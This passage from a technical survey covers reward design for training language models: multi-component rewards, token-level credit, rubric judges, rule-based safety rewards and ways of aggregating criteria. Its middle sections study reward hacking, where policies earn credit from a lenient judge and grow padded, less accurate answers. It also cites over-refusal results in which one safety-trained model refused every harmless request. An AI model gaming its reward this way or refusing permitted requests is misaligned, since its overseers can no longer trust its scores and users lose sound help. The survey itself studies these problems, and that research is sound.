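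The stage bonus does not have the form that Ng and colleagues require. Like the bonus in the loop example, it rewards the robot when the estimated stage advances, with no penalty when the stage falls back. A robot could in principle collect it repeatedly by closing the case and opening it again. Shi and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their method partly trained the robot to imitate successful attempts, which would discourage it. A designer without that protection could subtract the same amount when the robot goes back a stage.

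### One value function for each component

Even when rewards arrive at every step, a single critic has to predict the sum of all the components. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns a separate value function, a prediction of future reward, for each component. The system adds these predictions only when it chooses an action. A component usually depends on a small part of the situation, so its value function is easier to learn than one for the total.

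They applied the method to the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Each pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward component. The system learned nearly 1,800 value functions, each covering about a thousand states, while the full game has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. It scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning system. A standard method given similar information about the positions of objects scored 2,423, so having this information does not explain the gain. But the new system also had other built-in knowledge, such as separate predictions for reaching each place on the map, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the reward.

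Adding the separate predictions together can also lead the agent to choose badly. Each prediction is calculated as if the agent will pursue only that component from the next move onwards. Suppose that three corridors meet at a junction, with a fruit two steps along each, and that γ is 0.9. At the junction, each fruit contributes 0.9² to the sum, for a total of 2.43. After one step into a corridor, the agent can eat the nearby fruit or go back. Eating it scores 1 + 2 × 0.9⁴ = 2.31, because the other two fruits are then four steps away, while going back scores 2.43. The agent therefore goes back, and keeps moving between the junction and the corridors without eating anything.

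Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that summing the components' value functions generally does not lead to an optimal policy. They also tried value functions that assume random movement for every component. These add up exactly because they all predict the results of the same behaviour, and they gave better results in a test where the agent collected fruit on a grid. MacGlashan and colleagues later used separate value functions mainly to find out which components influence an agent. GRPO has no critic to split, so methods for language models divide the advantage instead.

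### Separate advantages for separate parts of an answer

Some responses have parts that serve different purposes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, trained models that answer questions about images by first describing the image and then reasoning to an answer. A correct answer earns one reward. The description earns another if the same model answers the question correctly from the description alone.

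An early version of the method added these rewards to a format reward. A later version computes separate advantages for the description and the answer. The table compares the average scores on seven test sets of the later version and a model that Li and colleagues trained on the same data without the description reward.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
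| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Training took 13 hours with the method and 10.5 without it. Li and colleagues do not compare separate advantages with a sum, so the gains may come from the extra reward rather than from where the advantages were applied. Their early version, which used the sum, beat the same kind of baseline by 2.3 points with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 1.4 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Separate advantages gave gains of 1.7 and 1.5 points, on a slightly different collection of tests. The description reward also has a loophole, since a description that simply states the answer would pass the check.

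Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, apply each objective's advantage only to the block of text it concerns. They test this on mathematics problems where the model also estimates how likely its solution is to be right. A fair baseline for the later block is hard to find because that block's reward depends on what came before.

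For example, suppose four responses each state a confidence c and receive a reward of 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. Two solutions are right, with confidences of 90% and 70%, and two are wrong, with confidences of 70% and 50%. The rewards are 0.99, 0.91, 0.51 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.79. The last response scores 0.04 below the mean, so training would discourage its stated confidence of 50%, even though this was closer to the truth than the 70% stated for the other wrong solution.

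One remedy is to sample several confidence statements after each solution and compare them, but this takes much more computation. Pavlenko and colleagues instead compare responses that reached the same intermediate outcome. The two wrong solutions have a mean confidence score of 0.63, so the response with 50% confidence is now 0.12 above its baseline. The researchers report that the method reduces interference between the rewards and performs about as well as a leading method that relies on a specially designed reward.

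Withholding a block's reward from the words after it removes only noise, because those words cannot have affected the block's score. Earlier words can have affected it, so confining the reward to the block can deprive them of useful feedback. For example, a wrong answer about an image may result from a poor description, and an answer reward that reaches only the answer would give no incentive to describe the image better. The separate reward for descriptions partly fills this gap.

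### Finding the words that earned each reward

Many responses have no such clear divisions. A database query can have the right format and run without errors but return the wrong result because of one symbol. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MRTPO (Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization), which looks for the tokens relevant to each reward. It starts from GDPO's separately normalised advantages and changes only how they are spread over the response.

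The method uses the information that verifiers need to judge a response. Each verifier is a program that checks one reward component. For a database query, the information could be the required format, the error message from the database or a correct reference query. The model first reads the prompt with the information for all the rewards. It then goes through the response it has already written, and the method records the probabilities the model gives every possible next token at each position. The method repeats this with the information for one reward left out. If the probabilities at a position change a lot, that position is relevant to that reward.

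The relevance q is a distance between the two sets of probabilities, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. Reward k's advantage at token t is then multiplied by

wₖₜ = (1 − β) + β × qₖₜ / (average qₖ over the response)

Zhai and colleagues set β to 0.5, so half of each advantage is spread evenly and half is distributed by relevance. The weights average 1 over the response, so the average advantage stays the same. A limit on total reallocation prevents extreme values.

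The method can change what happens to the four example responses. Response A is correct but long and badly laid out, and under GDPO each of its tokens had a sum of −0.23. If a decisive step in its solution has three times the average relevance to correctness and none to format, its weights are 2 for correctness and 0.5 for format. A layout token with the reverse relevance has weights of 0.5 and 2. Length stays evenly spread, for reasons explained below. The table ignores the limit on reallocation.

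| Token | Correctness | Format | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, decisive step | +3.00 | −0.43 | −0.87 | +1.70 |
| A, layout | +0.75 | −1.73 | −0.87 | −1.85 |
| C, mistaken step | −1.00 | +0.43 | +0.87 | +0.30 |
| C, layout | −0.25 | +1.73 | +0.87 | +2.35 |

Training now reinforces the step that led to A's correct answer and discourages A's poor layout. No choice of weights could do both if the rewards applied to the whole response.

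### Results and costs of token-level credit

Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on three tasks. For database queries, the rewards covered format, whether the query ran, and whether it returned the right result. For instruction following, each of the 5 to 13 constraints in a prompt had its own reward. The table gives average accuracy over several test sets and training runs.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
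|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3 billion | 65.4% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Database queries, 7 billion | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Instructions, 4 billion | 61.1% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Instructions, 7 billion | 56.5% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

The third task was tool calling, with rewards for format and correctness. MRTPO's overall accuracy was 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points higher than GDPO's, and training with MRTPO produced the required format much sooner. After 10 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used that format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO. The format check depends on a few tags, which get only a small share of the format advantage when it is spread evenly across the response.

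Zhai and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with the number of rewards. They point to IFBench, which tests instruction following with constraints not seen in training, where MRTPO beat GDPO by 2.4 and 3.2 points. The averages in the table support this less clearly. The average gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points for instruction following, smaller than the 1.3 and 1.6 points for database queries, which had only three rewards. On one of the other instruction tests, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with MRTPO than with GDPO. The tasks also differ in ways other than the number of rewards.

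Two experiments on database queries with the 7-billion-parameter model give better evidence about what caused the gain. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO, so the weights helped only when they fell on the right tokens. When the researchers used one set of weights for all the rewards, accuracy was 72.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from finding important tokens, and a smaller part from finding different tokens for each reward.

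The method locates rewards only roughly. When a response satisfied a constraint in the instruction task, about 30% of the relevance fell on the text that the checking program reads, which made up about a tenth of the response. The match was closer for a required closing phrase, which made up about 4% of the tokens and received about 40% of the relevance.

MRTPO needs no additional model or human labels, but each training step takes 10% to 20% longer than with GDPO. The increase is modest because the program skips a reward whenever all responses in a group score the same on it. It had to replay only 12% to 21% of the combinations of response and reward.

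### Components that concern the whole response

Response length is a property of the whole text, so Zhai and colleagues spread the length advantage evenly across the response. Other components can end up spread almost evenly without a special rule. For constraints on bulleted lines, for example, the relevant text made up 86% of the tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model's responses and received 89% of the relevance.

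Spreading rewards evenly leaves some of the original conflict in place. In the table for the four responses, the mistaken step in response C still has a positive sum of 0.30 because C was short. A gate that lets only correct answers earn the length point can fix this. No response in the group then earns the point, since A is too long and the others are wrong, so the length column disappears and the mistaken step's sum falls to −0.57. Placing rewards on tokens therefore complements the priorities a designer sets between components but does not replace them.

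Tone, coherence and consistency also depend on how the parts of a response fit together. When two sentences contradict each other, either one may be wrong. A designer could write one of these qualities as a criterion and compare the model's predictions with and without that criterion, but Zhai and colleagues have not tested MRTPO on criteria that need a judge.

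## Writing criteria and having a model score them

No program can check whether medical advice is sound or a refusal is tactful. To train a model on such qualities, designers write the standard as a rubric and have a judge model score each response against it. The same procedure can turn a safety policy or rules about when an agent must ask for permission into a reward.

### From a written standard to a number

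The designer drafts the criteria, gives each one a weight and asks the judge for a verdict on every criterion. The usual reward is the share of the available weight that a response earns:

R = (w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here K is the number of criteria, wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

*Rubrics as Rewards* gives a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for the whole deficit, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the deficit too fast is risky. The table applies shortened versions of the criteria to two invented answers. The partial-dose answer recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk of giving more. The full-dose answer sets out the patient's data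 and the calculation, calls the acidosis severe, and recommends all 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Partial dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Explains that the first dose is partial, to avoid complications | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
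| 5. Includes the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Says the deficit is severe and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The partial-dose answer earns 2.6 of the 5.3 points, a reward of 0.49. The full-dose answer earns 1.7 points, a reward of 0.32.

*Rubrics as Rewards* writes its pitfall criteria so that a response earns points for avoiding a common mistake, while other rubrics subtract points for making it. Under GRPO, the two versions train the policy identically because their rewards differ by the same constant for every response to a prompt.

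*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) instructs its judge to mark each criterion as satisfied, violated, or not applicable if the relevant situation never arose. For each violation, the judge must quote the offending step word for word. The judge must also avoid guessing whether the agent finally succeeded, so that a good outcome does not excuse a bad step.

### The recipe in *Rubrics as Rewards*

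The researchers had language models draft a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer as a source of expert knowledge. They asked the models for criteria that cover many aspects of quality and make sense without outside information, each marked with its importance. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 16 responses per question, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

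They tried the formula above and an alternative in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated responses without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent because that test doesn't use rubrics.

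A smaller experiment separated the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, drafted without a reference | 32.0% |
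| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, drafted from a reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points to the judge's rating, and a rubric drafted from a reference added 12. The rubric therefore contributed something beyond the expert knowledge in the reference. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model writing them had a reference answer.

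Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Policies trained with judges of different sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with a rubric, and between 0.220 and 0.254 without one. A 7-billion-parameter judge, the worst without a rubric, improved the most with one.

### OpenAI's rules for refusals

OpenAI had already used a similar procedure for safety. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it apologises briefly, refuses clearly or criticises the user. They then wrote rules that rank combinations of these statements. If the model should refuse a request, a short, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a response with forbidden content. If the request is harmless, an answer ranks above a refusal.

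During training, a grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_help comes from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Most of the features φ are the grader's probabilities, and the rest are the probabilities that the response belongs to each rank. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse briefly or refuse with more care.

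The researchers fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They generated four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair in which response a ranks above response b, the fitting procedure reduces the loss

max(0, 1 + R_b − R_a)

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Because R includes the helpfulness score, the fitted weights are large enough to overcome that score wherever it favours the wrong response. The researchers could also check the ranking on held-out examples before reinforcement learning. The method needed 518 human-labelled responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

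The researchers compared models trained with PPO on helpfulness alone, with human safety ratings added, and with the rules. Members of the team rated the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

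The model trained with the rules was slightly less safe than the one trained on human ratings, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. An earlier version of the human-ratings model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. Its training data contained too few examples that marked such refusals as bad, and the researchers corrected this before making the comparison above.

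The grader had to be large. The smallest model was 43.8% accurate on the labelled responses and the largest was 93.6% accurate. Policies trained with smaller graders also refused more harmless requests.

### Mixing rubrics with rewards that a program can check

Developers have since combined judged rewards with rewards that a program can verify. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model itself to give feedback on open-ended questions, with several votes per judgement. Voting raised its average accuracy at identifying the better of two responses from 87.0% to 89.6% on RewardBench, a test for judge models. For its later V3.2 model, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards, a length penalty and a reward for consistent language on reasoning and agent tasks. On general tasks, a judge model scored each response against a rubric specific to its prompt.

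Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, divided the work in a similar way for its Kimi K2 model. According to DigitalOcean's summary of the technical report, programs scored responses 1 or 0 in areas such as mathematics, coding, faithfulness and safety. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own responses using written principles. Some principles described general values such as clarity, and others prohibited specific habits such as opening with praise. According to another summary, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot also trained K2's judging ability during this stage, using tasks with verifiable answers.

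Both developers mainly used different rewards for different prompts. A program checks answers to mathematics problems and a judge scores essays, so the two rewards do not compete when responses to the same prompt are compared. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead adds several rewards together for each response. It trains agents to write research reports, using a rubric score and smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use. The rewards in this sum can dilute one another. The rubric score has the largest weight because it is the main measure of the report's content.

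The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better together than either did alone. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports training GLM 4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model, on customer-support tasks with expert-written rubrics. The model improved by 11.4 percentage points on unseen tasks of the same kind and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use and customer service.

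### When the judge gives credit it should not

Including an overseer's verdict in the reward also puts optimisation pressure on the overseer, because the policy learns to produce whatever the overseer approves, even by mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results but did not contribute to the training reward.

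Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit on 300 test prompts and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority before training.

| Subject and judge | Agreement with panel | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | New credits rejected by panel |
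|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also began with about 39% of new credits rejected, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points.

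The share of rejected credits can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more, simply because genuine improvements become rarer while the judge keeps making errors at the same rate. HealthBench gives clearer evidence of harm, since its criteria and grader were separate from those used in training. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

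Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

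Two such errors are enough to reverse the ranking of the answers under the bicarbonate rubric. The full-dose answer meets half of criterion 4, because it shows the calculation but leaves out the lower dose. It also meets half of criterion 6, because it describes the acidosis as severe without advising caution. If a lenient judge marks both criteria as met, the answer's reward rises from 0.32 to 0.51, above the partial-dose answer's 0.49, and training favours the riskier advice.

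The panel also consists of models. On about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, in line with the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The judges therefore rank in the same order against human experts as against the panel, but the gap between them is smaller.

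Running three large models at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this narrowing correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, while nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

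### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three panel models to compare the untrained medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The table gives the ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The HealthBench columns give ratings for the same models on that test's prompts.

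| Quality | Test prompts, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics mostly specified what answers should include. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the answers' safety ratings did not improve.

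The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

These findings are correlations from one run per setting, so they do not prove that the missing penalties caused the decline. Researchers also dispute whether adding up the criteria contributes to the problem. In the comparison without a rubric, judges were told to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer over a long one with several errors, so a reader who values completeness might be less critical of the trained model. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns errors and unwanted content, the overall decline was much smaller.

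Judge quality and rubric coverage both mattered. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the overall decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, according to one panel member's ratings.

### Redrafting the bicarbonate rubric

Several criteria in the bicarbonate rubric reward the wrong things. Criterion 5 gives 0.7 for repeating blood values from the question. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, instructs its writers to test for action rather than acknowledgement, and for explanation rather than observation. Criteria 2 and 3 should stay because they do this by requiring a dose and a reason. Criterion 5 can be removed.

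Criteria 1 and 4 both give points for the calculation, so it is worth 1.7 points, while the correct dose is worth only 1.0. The drafting instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026) forbid such double credit. Criterion 4 also combines two requirements, which makes the most common judging error more likely. *GIM* (2026), another benchmark, has its writers split such criteria and state the expected value in each one, so that the judge doesn't have to work it out. A single criterion, "calculates the full requirement as 780 mEq", can replace both.

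The pitfall in criterion 7 penalises a response for omitting a risk that criterion 3 already rewards it for explaining. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which drafts criteria for coding agents, rules out such pairs. It reserves penalties for visible harm, such as an unsupported claim, and does not apply them just because something desirable is missing. Here the harm is a recommendation to give the full amount within four hours.

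| Revised criterion | Weight | Partial dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that the first dose is partial, to avoid complications | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Calculates the full requirement as 780 mEq | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending the full amount within four hours | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The partial-dose answer now scores 0.79 and the full-dose answer 0.21. The right penalty was easy to find because the bad answer was already known. The pitfalls in *Rubrics as Rewards* may have made little difference because the model that wrote them had to predict which mistakes the policy would make. *QUBRIC* (2026) reduces this guesswork by giving the drafting model a response from the policy and a stronger one, and prompting it to turn the flaws in the policy's response into criteria.

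The revised rubric would still give full marks to an answer with the right dose, three pages of padding and a false claim about another drug. No one can list every such fault for every question, so some criteria have to be general, such as "makes no false medical claim". General criteria are a poor substitute for specific ones: when *Rubrics as Rewards* used one fixed list for all prompts, the policy did worse because the list missed what each question required. But a few general penalties can supplement a specific rubric if they are large enough to offset the reward for adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing targeted penalties and different weights, but have not done so. A program can count words, so the judge only has to assess whether they are needed.

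The designer must also decide whether a criterion allows partial credit. With yes-or-no verdicts, an answer that recommends 200 mEq earns no more on the dose criterion than one that recommends 780, but a graded score could separate them. *DR Tulu* allows scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and *DEEPRUBRIC* uses whole numbers from 0 to 4. Graded scores give the judge more boundaries to get right, so each score needs a description. For the dose, a designer with medical advice could define the range that earns half credit, and the judge would only have to compare numbers.

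## Turning a checklist of criteria into one reward

Once a judge has given a verdict on each criterion, an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one reward. The usual rule is the weighted sum from the previous section. A designer can instead have the judge give one overall score for the whole list, or divide the criteria into groups and give reward for a group only when all of its criteria are met.

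### How easy criteria buy back a missed one

When a reward adds up the points for each criterion, points from easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, which is called compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a rubric for answering a patient who has been in a car accident and asks what could be causing pain in the neck and abdomen. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. Listing the warning signs that call for urgent care is worth 10 points. Stating that the pain followed the accident, which the patient has just said, is worth 8, and mentioning whiplash or a strained neck muscle is worth 7. An answer that meets these last two criteria but leaves out the warning signs scores 5 points more than one that lists the warning signs but meets neither.

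Suppose that the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and that the weights add up to W. The expected reward under a sum is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_m p_m) / W

Raising pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1 × wᵢ/W to this reward, regardless of what else the answer contains or how hard the criterion is to meet. Judging how urgently a patient needs care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If the two criteria have equal weights, the same increase in pᵢ on either one adds the same amount to the reward.

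Criteria with equal weights may still affect the reward unequally, as components on different scales do. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate met from unmet criteria correctly but by different margins. If a judge scores one criterion 0.9 when met and 0.1 when unmet, and another 0.6 and 0.4, meeting the first adds four times as much reward. Yes-or-no verdicts remove this imbalance but produce many ties.

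### Paying only for a complete group

A joint group earns its whole weight if the response meets every criterion in it, and nothing otherwise. If a group has weight G and n criteria, and the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the group's expected contribution is

(G / W) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Raising p₁ by a small amount d therefore adds

d × (G / W) × p₂ × … × pₙ

Meeting a criterion now adds to the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the other criteria in its group are met. The group in the example below has four criteria of equal weight. The policy seldom gives the critical recommendation but usually meets the three easy criteria. The last two columns show how fast the expected reward rises with the chance of meeting a criterion, as a share of the group's weight.

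| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Pay under a sum | Pay in a joint group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical recommendation | 10% | 25% | 73% |
| Each easy criterion | 90% | 25% | 8% |

With a summed reward, the policy gains as much from improving an easy criterion as from improving the critical one. In the joint group, it gains nine times as much from improving the critical recommendation as from improving an easy criterion, because the critical recommendation is usually the only criterion not met.

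The incentive weakens if the policy is poor at everything. If it meets each of the four criteria half the time, meeting any one of them adds only 12.5% of the group's weight to the expected reward, half as much as under the sum. Complete responses also become rare. In the table's example, only 7% of responses meet every criterion in the group, so more than half of the batches of eight responses to one prompt have no complete response. Other groups in the same rubric can still give those responses different rewards, which is a reason to have several groups instead of one.

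Assuming independence is a simplification, since a policy that reasons well about a case tends to meet several criteria together. But the formula still shows why a joint group gives little reward for isolated facts.

### Coverage rose and appropriateness fell

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested these rules by training Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medical prompts from the RubricHub collection. Every version used GRPO with 64 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and 300 steps. Doubao-mini judged the responses during training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the trained policies.

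The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria that come with each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the response makes the right decision for the specific user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

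Their own method, ProRubric, has a language model divide each checklist into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and adds a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit. For the car accident, the four groups cover the emergency, the possible causes, the examinations to expect, and clear communication. The emergency group is worth 59 of the 233 points, and an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent loses all 59. Adding facts about whiplash cannot restore those points, though it can still help earn the points for possible causes.

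The table gives averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation across runs for appropriateness.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 |
| Joint groups, original wording | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 |
| One overall score, original wording | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 |
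| ProRubric with partial credit for a group | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. In a separate set of runs with the same settings, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. A user who wrote only "My baby has a fever" received a 10,890-character answer that met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case, while ProRubric's 5,277-character answer met both.

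Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and using one overall score recovered 10.7. ProRubric did no better than the overall score in medicine, so rewriting the criteria was not necessary for the gain there. ProRubric's failure clauses may have added about two points, but this is uncertain because the runs differed by about that much and the researchers removed only the clauses that matched certain phrases.

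Partial credit for a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the strict rule was not essential either. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself. With a single group, about two-thirds of the batches produced no update because every response to the prompt received the same reward. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, but appropriateness did not suffer.

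The pattern was the same at 8 billion parameters. Appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the overall score.

### Ruling out other causes

Length alone cannot explain the loss of appropriateness. Training on the sum quadrupled the average answer length to 11,700 characters. When the researchers halved the response limit, answers shrank by 42% to 6,800 characters, but appropriateness barely changed. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened ones, at 9,800 characters, but more appropriate. However, even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

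Changing the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria marked critical, gave no weight to duplicate and formatting criteria, and subtracted points for unnecessary tests. Critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list, so the policy could still earn a lot of reward from the rest.

A penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness mainly by preventing learning. With the strongest penalty, the policy trained on the sum scored 49.3 for appropriateness but only 28.4 for coverage. ProRubric with a moderate penalty balanced the two better, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. Under the strongest penalty, ProRubric's appropriateness score rose to 53.6, still slightly below the untrained model's, but its coverage fell to 28.4.

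No version of reinforcement learning matched the untrained model's appropriateness, but supervised training did. A model trained to imitate RubricHub's example responses, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same coverage as ProRubric. Higher coverage therefore need not reduce appropriateness. But imitation lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

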